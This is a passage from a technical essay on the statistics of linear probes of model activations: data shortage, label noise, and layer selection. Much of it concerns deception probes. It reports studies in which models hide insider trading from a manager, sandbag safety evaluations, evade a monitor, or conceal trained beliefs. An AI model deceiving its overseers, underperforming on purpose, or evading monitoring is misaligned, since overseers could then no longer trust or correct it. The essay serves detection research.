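| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Weakly encoded concepts need by far the most data, and they are also the ones a researcher is most likely to declare absent.

In this setting, a test R² of zero is actually evidence that the concept is present. If the activations contained nothing about the label, the fitted weights would be pure noise, and 400 examples would give an R² of about −1. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of what the best linear probe could reach:

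best R² = 1 − (1 − test R²) × (n − d − 1)/(n − 1).

For a test R² of zero and 400 examples, the estimated R² of the best linear probe is 0.50. The trained probe's correlation would be about 0.50 even though its R² is zero, because correlation ignores the inflated scale of the predictions. The best linear probe's correlation would be 0.71. The rearranged formula applies only to plain least squares. Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that the original formula understates the error when samples are small and features take extreme values more often than under a Gaussian distribution.

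Hai and Li (2026) measured a similar shortfall in language models in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They trained probes on six models to predict which demographic group a sentence mentions. In one condition, only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group and the rest had random labels, which capped the AUROC at about 0.755. With 300 sentences, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The randomly labeled sentences therefore account for a loss of about 0.245 from a perfect score of 1, and Hai and Li attribute the remaining 0.03 to 0.08 to limited training data. When every sentence mentioned a group, all the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 with 680 sentences.

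### More dimensions than examples

With fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and the formula no longer applies. A common choice is the set with the smallest weights. With 500 examples and 5,120 uncorrelated Gaussian dimensions, and the concept again explaining half the variance, this choice gives a test R² of about zero and a correlation of about 0.15.

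Adding examples can make an unregularised probe worse. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) proves for two simple models that test error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples. A researcher with 5,120 dimensions who goes from 500 examples to 5,000 could see the probe's score fall sharply, although the model being probed hasn't changed.

Regularisation largely prevents this by penalising large weights during training. In the example with 200 dimensions and 400 examples, halving every prediction would raise R² from zero to 0.25. The usual penalty on squared weights does better than uniform halving when the concept lies in directions where activations vary most, because it shrinks those weights least. But it can make the probe miss a concept that lies in a direction with little variance. Tyagi and Heimersheim used regularised linear probes in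 their experiments with a handful of positive examples, and kept the penalty's strength fixed to avoid setting aside scarce positives for tuning.

Researchers can also reduce the number of dimensions before training. If they keep r dimensions and thereby lose an amount B of the variance that the concept explained, the error becomes

test error = (σ² + B) × (1 + r/(n − r − 1)).

Suppose researchers keep 50 of the 200 dimensions, and this lowers the explained share of variance from 0.5 to 0.4. With 400 examples, R² rises from zero to 0.31. With 1,000 examples, it falls slightly, from 0.375 to 0.37. Keeping 50 dimensions and keeping all 200 give the same R² at 951 examples. The formula assumes that the choice of dimensions doesn't depend on the training labels. Principal component analysis meets this condition if researchers run it on separate, unlabelled activations, since it ranks directions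 only by how much the activations vary along them.

More elaborate features don't necessarily help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on the output of sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero. With training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, adding these probes to the available methods did not improve performance on average.

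### Noisy training labels

Label errors raise σ², so they worsen the effect of having too few training examples. Suppose the labels in the first example have a reliability of 0.64. The concept then explains only 0.32 of their variance, and 1,000 training examples give a test R² of 0.15 instead of 0.375. Dividing by the reliability corrects for noise in the test labels, but raises the score only to 0.23. The remaining gap comes from worse probe weights, which correcting the test score can't fix.

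Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, studied how this damage depends on the number of dimensions. They trained linear probes on three image classifiers, using 5,000 photographs from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. They replaced up to 40% of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels clean. They then repeated the training with only the leading principal components of the activations.

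| Image classifier | Accuracy with clean labels | 40% wrong, all dimensions | 40% wrong, best number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% |

EfficientNet-B0 has 1,280 dimensions, and its probe did best with about 60 components. The first 40 components accounted for about 99% of the measured differences between the class averages in all three networks, so the remaining dimensions mainly let the probe memorise wrong labels. Random projections to fewer dimensions recovered 27 of the 36 percentage points for EfficientNet-B0, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having fewer weights to fit.

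However, when Wang and Zhang tuned the regularisation on 1,000 clean labels, probes with all dimensions beat those with reduced dimensions in all six noisy settings. For EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, tuning the regularisation gave 85.9%, while choosing the number of components on the same clean labels gave 84.1%. A low score from a probe with default settings is therefore weak evidence of absence when the labels are noisy.

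These results come only from image networks with artificial, random label errors. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using all dimensions was still best when 20% of the labels were wrong. Tuning also depends on some clean labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that validation data becomes unreliable for choosing between probes when its labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

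### Learning curves

A researcher can check for a shortage of data by training the probe on, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and plotting the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the probe hasn't reached the best score it could get with more data. This check requires no assumptions about how the activations are distributed. Each size needs several random draws, because the score from a small training set can depend heavily on which examples are drawn.

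*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* fitted such curves for three concepts, with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and eight draws per size. The fitted curve was

score(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where L is the starting level, U the level the curve approaches, k its steepness and m the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its gain. The median m was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. If L is 0.5, U is 0.95, k is 1 and m is 164, the expected AUROC is 0.65 with 80 examples and 0.85 with 590. With an m of 22, it is already 0.85 with 80 examples. A study that used 80 examples for both concepts could mistake a difference in how much data they need for a difference in what the model represents.

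The three concepts needed similarly little data when the probe was trained and tested on one kind of conversation, with a median m of 7 to 11. They differed in how well probes generalized from other kinds. When the training data included no examples of the kind being tested, high-stakes probes still achieved 95% of their usual gain, but instruction probes achieved only two thirds. For a concept such as instruction-following, adding more varied examples will therefore help more than adding more of the same kind.

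A learning curve that flattens out shows only that more of the same data won't help. When the model that wrote the training conversations was given only the definition of instruction-following, the average AUROC at 590 examples was 0.71. The same type of probe reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.98 when trained on the evaluation data itself. This measured ceiling shows that the low score came from the training data.

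Extrapolating the curve is less reliable than reading it, because very different values of U can fit the early part equally well. For example, the exponential extrapolation in leave-one-out prediction levels off too soon. Curves for unregularised probes are especially hard to extrapolate because error peaks near n = d. A wide interval for U is a reason to collect more data, and a pilot study can help plan how much. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses a small first dataset to estimate how many examples a researcher needs to tell two probing set-ups apart.

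In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, larger Qwen-3 models often needed fewer positive examples to reach a given score. A larger model's higher score at one small training size may therefore be weak evidence of which model would score higher with ample data.

### Planting a signal of known strength

Learning curves may stay flat at chance if the dataset is much too small. Researchers can plant a signal to test whether the procedure would have detected one. They keep the real activations, make up labels that depend on them in a known way, and train and test the probe exactly as before. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, includes a control that simulates labels from five real features and checks that the analysis finds them. A null result is informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size.

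For a probe with 200 dimensions and 400 examples, planted labels that are half signal and half noise would give an average R² of zero. This would show that a researcher who takes an R² of zero to mean a concept is absent will miss even a strong one. Repeating the test with stronger and weaker signals shows how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it reliably.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) checked a negative result about descriptions of neural networks during training by adding a known signal at several strengths and rerunning the whole analysis each time. Detection became reliable only when the added signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal in the real descriptions, and the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

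Small signals are harder to detect when a probe uses more features. In simulations for *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) with 10,000 examples, a gain had to be at least 0.0030 nats (a unit of information) to be detected 80% of the time with 8 features, and at least 0.0049 nats with 22. The largest gain in one set of real linear-probe results was 0.0021 nats, below both thresholds, so the paper never concludes that an effect is exactly zero.

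The planted signal should resemble the concept in question. A signal in the direction of greatest variance is easy to find, so finding it doesn't show that the probe could find a concept in a direction where activations vary little. The signal's strength also needs a meaningful scale. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) planted signals in simulated brain responses and found the strength at which detection reached 80%, but warns that this threshold doesn't correspond to signal strength in real recordings. For probes, the share of label variance the planted signal explains is a convenient scale, because researchers can compare it directly with R².

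### Estimating the best fit without finding it

The usual way to calculate the best possible score from the same few examples is badly biased. Hai and Li simulated two identical groups with 768 dimensions and 300 examples. The usual estimate of the distance between the groups was 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of 0.99, although the true distance was zero. Using separate halves of the data to estimate the difference between the groups reduced the estimated distance to 0.50.

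Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, found a way to estimate how much of a label the best linear probe could explain, even with too few examples to train that probe. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated and that each dimension, like the label, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let xᵢ be the activations for example i and yᵢ its label. The estimate is

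best R² ≈ average of yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) over all pairs of different examples.

If the label depends on the activations, examples with similar labels tend to have activations that point in similar directions, so the average product is positive. The average of yx over many examples gives the weights of the best linear probe. A single example gives a very noisy estimate of these weights, but the noise in two different examples is independent, so the product for a pair equals, on average, the sum of the squared weights. This sum equals the best R², which the method can therefore estimate without determining the individual weights.

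For a weak concept, the typical error is about √(2d)/n. With 5,120 uncorrelated dimensions, it is about 0.2 for 500 examples and 0.1 for 1,000. If the concept explains half the variance, 500 examples would give an estimate of roughly 0.5 ± 0.2, whereas the unregularised probe trained on the same examples had an R² of about zero. The number of examples needed for the estimate grows with √d, while the number needed to learn the weights grows with d. Kong and Valiant also show that no method can fundamentally improve on the √d scaling.

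Real activations are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others, which biases the simple average. If the average variance is 1 and the concept lies in a direction with a variance of 0.1, the method gives a tenth of the true R². Kong and Valiant correct for this by combining products along chains of three or more examples, but the correction needs more data. If some directions may have almost no variance, the number of examples has to grow as d^(1−√ε) to estimate the unexplained variance to within about ε. For an error of 0.01, that is d^0.9, which removes most of the reduction in the number of examples. If the variances can be arbitrarily small and the weights arbitrarily large, no method can succeed with far fewer than d examples.

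Probing researchers can more easily run the model on plenty of unlabelled text, estimate the correlations between activations, and rescale the activations so that they are roughly uncorrelated. They need at least as many unlabelled examples as activation dimensions, and the text has to resemble the labelled prompts. Kong and Valiant partly rescaled their features this way to estimate how well wine descriptions predict the wines' scores, and they report accurate estimates.

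Their classification method assumes that both classes are equally common, so it doesn't suit rare behaviour such as deception. Researchers can still treat yes-or-no labels as numbers and estimate R² after rescaling the activations, although rare positives make the estimate noisier. This R² is for the best linear probe, including any shortcuts it could use, and researchers still need to compare it with a floor.

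### Why held-out accuracy can fall below chance

Small datasets can also produce scores clearly worse than guessing. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on true and false statements about cities and on a second set of negated statements. In a later experiment, each set had about 1,500 statements, while the activations of LLaMA-2-13B had 5,120 dimensions. The experiment trained unregularised logistic regression probes on 80% of each set, and some scored below 50% on the remaining 20%. It included a version of the model with shuffled weights, for which predicting truth should be close to fitting random labels.

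The likely cause is that the training and test sets are split from a fixed, balanced set. Suppose the data contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets five true and three false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learns to label statements about India as true then gets both wrong. The same problem arises when the training set gets more false statements than true ones, so chance patterns in the training data tend to be reversed in the test data.

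In an extreme example, a classifier labels each of 50 true and 50 false statements with the majority label of the other 99. Those 99 always contain one more statement with the label opposite to the one being predicted, so the accuracy is 0%.

Such a below-chance score doesn't mean that the model represents the opposite of the truth, and flipping the probe's answers would not make it a truth detector. The same effect can also cancel out a weak real signal. Larger datasets reduce the effect, and a follow-up used 10,000 inputs to check that the very low scores disappeared. Researchers can also draw the training and test sets independently, or keep all statements about a country in the same set if each country has equal numbers of true and false statements. For an existing split, they can shuffle the labels within each country and rerun the whole procedure to find the correct chance level.

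### Choosing the layer on the test set

Picking the best layer by its test score makes probes look better than they should, whereas the biases discussed so far mostly make them look worse. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.058. If a model had 32 layers with independent scores, the best score would average about 0.62 even if no layer contained the concept. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real bias is smaller.

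Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured this bias in models of the brain's electrical activity. They compared the best test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data:

selection penalty = highest test score − test score of the layer chosen on validation data.

Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and training condition, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of the 36, it changed whether an inner layer appeared to beat the output layer. Luck explains only part of the penalty, because choosing a layer using noisy validation data can also mean choosing one that really is worse. The true score of the best layer therefore tends to lie between the two scores.

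The bias can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model, split the words into three groups, and chose the layer for each group using the scores on the other two. The average penalty ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice could not inflate the scores on its evaluation sets. When there are too few positive examples for either approach, researchers can fix the layer in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did.

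Controls should also repeat the layer search. If a researcher picks the best of 32 layers for the real labels, they should do the same for the planted and shuffled labels, or the comparison will be unfair.

Repeating cross-validation with different random splits doesn't create new data. Hai and Li tested this on pure noise, using five random splits of the same examples. Treating the five results as independent produced false detections in 22% to 37% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. Even a single cross-validated AUROC varied about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the standard formula predicts, because its probes share training examples. So they multiplied the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, which brought false detections below 5% in all the valid settings. With 100 balanced examples, a cross-validated AUROC then has to exceed about 0.63 to count as better than chance.

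## When label errors are systematic: deception probes

Repeated labels can't reveal a mistake that all annotators share, so corrections for label noise treat it as signal. Deception labels are especially prone to such mistakes because annotators usually judge a model's beliefs and intentions using the same definition and assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose annotators rate how deceptive each transcript is, and all of them give higher ratings when the model is playing a character. Real deceptiveness (the concept) accounts for 0.5 of the variance in a rating, role-play (a shared artefact) for 0.3, and random noise for 0.2. Role-play and real deceptiveness are uncorrelated in this set of transcripts. Two annotators' ratings then correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A researcher would take 0.8 as the reliability and √0.8 ≈ 0.894 as the ceiling.

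| What the probe reads | Correlation with the ratings | After correction | Correlation with real deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness only | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Role-play only | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| The mix that best predicts the ratings | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A perfect deception probe appears to fall a fifth short of the achievable maximum, while a probe that doesn't track deception at all gets a respectable 0.61. Only a probe that has learned the annotators' mistake gets a perfect corrected score. Training on these ratings tends to produce that probe if the activations encode both deceptiveness and role-play.

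Extra annotators don't help. With ten per transcript, the reliability of the average rating rises to 0.98, which makes the researcher more confident in the corrected score, but the perfect deception probe still gets only 0.79.

Nor would a better divisor solve the problem. If r_C is the probe's correlation with the concept and r_A its correlation with the artefact, then

correlation with the ratings = √0.5 × r_C + √0.3 × r_A.

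An observed correlation of 0.55 could come from a probe with r_C = 0.77 and r_A = 0, or from one with r_C = 0 and r_A = 1. If a researcher knew the concept's share of the variance, they could divide by √0.5 instead of √0.8. This would give the perfect deception probe the correct score of 1.00, but it would also raise the role-play probe's score to 0.77.

### How researchers build deception probes

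Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Its main probe uses activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), describes the method. Each training pair has two prompts followed by the same reply, a true statement such as one about the blue whale. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. The method excludes the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

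The training labels therefore record the instruction the model was given, and the model tells no lies in the training data. The probe could also pick up anything else the instruction changes in the activations, such as a representation of playing a part.

The tests are closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers. In one, a model acting as a trading agent trades on an inside tip and then hides this from its manager. In another, called sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a role-playing test with 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging.

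Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the ranking results, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Three problems with the labels

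Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that these tests may not contain the deception that matters most. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways a label can be wrong even when every annotator would choose it.

A deceptive reply may be a reflex rather than a strategy. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a model summarises loan applications and another copy decides on them from the summaries. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording, which Smith and colleagues think is more likely. Telling the two apart takes experiments that change the circumstances.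 Similarly, if a dog whines at the door when it only wants to play, one way to test whether the whining is strategic is to see whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is sceptical.

The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK's procedure labels this reply dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha.

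Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK prompt. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so obedience alone doesn't explain the result well. If Gemini believed the prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a labeller who compares the answer with what Gemini says about itself elsewhere would call it a lie.

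In all three cases, annotators who follow the same rule will agree with each other, whether or not the rule picks out strategic deception.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to look for known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.

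Another way to label responses is to use the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, there is little doubt about the label. But deception without a stated plan gets labelled "honest". Every labeller who relies on the reasoning makes this error, and a probe that detects only talk about deceiving would look perfect when scored against these labels.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it, but the model may learn only to say the denial, without holding the belief. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, took models trained to hide their belief about the user's gender and tested them on tasks where that belief should matter. One task was translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed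 a male user 23% of the time. The team's own versions showed the intended belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type did much worse on these and similar models than on models prompted to lie. Their median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and their balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52. A language-model judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the team had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which favours such a judge. How researchers verify labels can therefore determine which detector looks best.

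A fourth option is to study naturally occurring deception, especially in agents whose actions can contradict their words. But real cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. The last option is to train the probe on simple cases and hope it generalises.

### When the text gives the answer away

Some label artefacts are visible in the transcript. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across settings. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging,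 compared with 0.89.

The study is good evidence that the unfiltered scores overstate how well probes detect silent misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. Removing text can also remove information, so the best score a probe could reach may have fallen too. A model trained to sandbag by reflex may also have nothing like an intention for a probe to detect. Separating these explanations would require an estimate of the best reachable score on the filtered data.

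*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes that detect malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. Missing information alone would lower AUROC only to 0.5, so the probes were still responding to something in the prompts that now correlated with the opposite label.

### More than one ceiling

Using a single ceiling also means assuming that "deception" is one thing. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different honest and deceptive instructions, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and no other factor explained more than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues then compared three choices of probe on ten deception datasets.

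| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 | – |
| One universal probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, from instructions about specific types of deception | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores. Luck explains only part of it, though. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, the probe designed for each type beat the original probe in 12 cases.

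Probes trained on part of the test dataset scored an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Random label errors can't be predicted, so they limit how high a probe can score. By the rule for AUROC, a score of 0.993 means that the error rates among labelled positives and labelled negatives add up to at most 0.014. Correcting for that much noise would raise an AUROC of 0.721 only to 0.724, so random label noise can't explain why the universal probe falls short.

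The high scores don't rule out systematic errors, because a probe can learn those errors. A probe that scores 0.993 may have learned the quirks of one dataset, like the mixed probe in the worked example. The universal probe's gain over chance is 74% of the gain for probes that target particular types of deception, which score 0.797. It is only 45% of the gain for the probes that score 0.993, which may also use the quirks of a dataset.

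A probe's overall score also depends on the mix of deception types in the test set. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 for outright lies and 0.55 for concealment, both measured against the same honest replies. If 80% of the deceptive replies are outright lies, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87. If only 20% are, it is 0.63, even though the probe and the model are the same. Researchers should therefore report the score and the ceiling separately for each type of deception.

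### Labels from independent methods

The most useful check is to label the same transcripts by a second method that is unlikely to produce the same errors. Suppose a second method in the worked example has the same shares of concept and noise, but an unrelated artefact in place of role-play. Labels from the two methods then correlate at only 0.5, although repeated labels from either method correlate at 0.8, and this difference shows that the labels contain artefacts.

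The second set of labels also makes the correction accurate. If the researcher grades the probes against the second set and uses a reliability of 0.5, the corrected scores equal the probes' true correlations with deceptiveness: 1.00 for the perfect deception probe, 0 for the role-play probe, and 0.79 for the mixed probe.

In practice, it is hard to find methods with unrelated artefacts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Among ten judges, the errors correlated at 0.21 on average. The effective number of independent judges is

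n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation),

which gives about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than five.

More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of leading models and small open models correlated at 0.07, so mixing the two groups provides more independent evidence than adding another company's best model. Using a different type of system doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge that was not a language model.

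Contradictions can expose some shared errors without any trusted labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models two claims of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset and method, this check caught between 5% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. A labelling team could similarly ask judges in separate runs whether a reply is deceptive and whether it is honest. But the check would miss errors where the judges consistently give the same wrong answer, because they would never contradict themselves.

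### A small expert-checked set

Experts can correct mistakes that ordinary labellers share by closely examining a transcript alongside the model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings. They first labelled a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said under neutral conditions. A stronger judge with more information then changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the original "sycophantic lies" were probably answers that had changed at random.

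Their data also contain a case of high agreement and low accuracy. For lies in games, each of five judges matched the panel's majority vote 95–100% of the time, but that vote matched a human annotator on only six of the ten examples the human checked. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

The expert set doesn't have to be very large. In the worked example, two probes both had an observed correlation of 0.55, but their true correlations were 0.77 and zero. With 100 expert-checked transcripts and little random error, the standard errors would be about 0.04 and 0.10, small enough to tell the probes apart. The researcher should choose the transcripts at random and grade the probe directly against the experts' labels, because a corrected reliability alone can't distinguish the two probes. Experts can also share a mistaken definition, so they should record why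 they chose each label.

### Testing for suspected artefacts

If a researcher already suspects an artefact, the best test is a set of examples in which the artefact and the true label disagree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) ran this kind of test on eight types of published probe. It had models answer about 1,500 factual questions, both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862 when every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt. When true and false answers both followed the character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

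A further test pointed to one cause: the same probe had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. The model was told to give its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. The probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it rated the wrong answer as more honest in 83% of pairs.

Whether 0.438 counts as a failure depends on the definition of deception. The team counts a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant says. If role-play isn't deception, neither answer is deceptive, and we shouldn't expect a deception probe to separate them. The bracket test is more damaging because square brackets don't make a wrong sum honest.

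When artefacts are hard to reverse, researchers can hold them constant. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset from the benchmark Liars' Bench in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply contained such a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. The team therefore also tested 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were true.

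On these replies, the three main directions based on deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions at Llama's middle layer. Another direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two of four models and narrowly on a third. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the separation may reflect topic rather than lying.

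Passing such tests doesn't rule out artefacts that nobody thought of. On Gemma 4, one of the probes tested by von Klinski and colleagues was nearly perfect on all three of their artefact tests, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

### The case for imperfect labels

Flawed labels can still produce a good probe. The mixed probe in the worked example correlates with real deceptiveness at 0.79, even though it fully learned the annotators' mistake. In transcripts without role-play, the artefact wouldn't vary, and the same probe would correlate perfectly with deceptiveness. How well such a probe works depends on whether the artefacts in its training labels also vary in the data where a developer uses it.

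Some probes generalise from very simple training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on plain facts, and it detected concealed insider trading. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained their new probe on elementary facts, but they included cases in which the prompt demanded a false answer. It kept an AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt, which suggests that researchers can remove a known artefact by choosing better training examples. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000.

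Transfer is convincing only if the artefacts don't transfer too. In *Rift*, a prompt to lie accompanied the lies in every language, so a probe that detects the instruction would also have passed. Results are weaker when the type of lie changes. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models as lie detectors, a more flexible method than training a linear probe. The detectors' AUROC was 0.95 on types of lie from the training data but only 0.70–0.75 on new types. Detection transferred better between similar settings than between similar motives. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

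Smith and colleagues accept that probes may generalise from simple lies to strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test this, because the test would need examples of strategic deception with trustworthy labels. How much this matters depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector can be useful in an audit even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, since investigators can follow up its alarms by other means. A developer who wants to state with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal can't rely on such a detector, because a probe that doesn't fire is reassuring only if it would have fired on strategic deception.

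## Deciding what the score allows one to claim

After estimating a floor, the label noise and the effect of limited data, researchers have to decide what to claim about the model. Three verdicts are enough, as long as researchers set the conditions for each before they see the score.

| Verdict | Condition | What the researchers can write |
|---|---|---|
| Has | The raw score beats the raw floor by more than their joint uncertainty | The activations at this layer hold information about the label beyond the floor |
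| Lacks | The upper limit of the corrected score is below a threshold fixed in advance, and the same procedure found a planted signal of that strength | A linear probe at this layer reads the concept less well than the threshold |
| Undetermined | Neither condition holds | The raw score, the floor and the range of plausible corrected scores |

A score can meet both conditions. With 50,000 test examples, an AUROC of 0.53 may be clearly above a floor of 0.51 but far below a threshold of 0.70. The verdict is then "has", but the researchers should add that the signal is below the threshold.

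### Why "has" needs no ceiling

Random label errors shrink every AUROC's margin above chance by the same factor, g = 1 − a − b, where a and b are the error rates among labelled positives and labelled negatives. If the same labels grade the probe (R) and the floor (F), then

corrected probe − corrected floor = (R − F) / g.

The correction divides both the difference and its standard error by g, so a known g cannot change whether the difference is significant. The usual mistake is to correct the probe's score but not the floor, which widens the gap even if the probe has learned nothing beyond the floor. Shared label errors are a separate problem, because a probe may predict the annotators' mistakes better than the text classifier does.

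The joint uncertainty is

SE(R − F) = √(SE_R² + SE_F² − 2c × SE_R × SE_F),

where c is the correlation between the errors of the two scores. It is usually positive when both come from the same test transcripts. Resampling the transcripts and recalculating both scores each time accounts for it automatically, but leaves out the variation that comes from training the probe and the floor on one particular sample.

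### When the correction is noisier than the score

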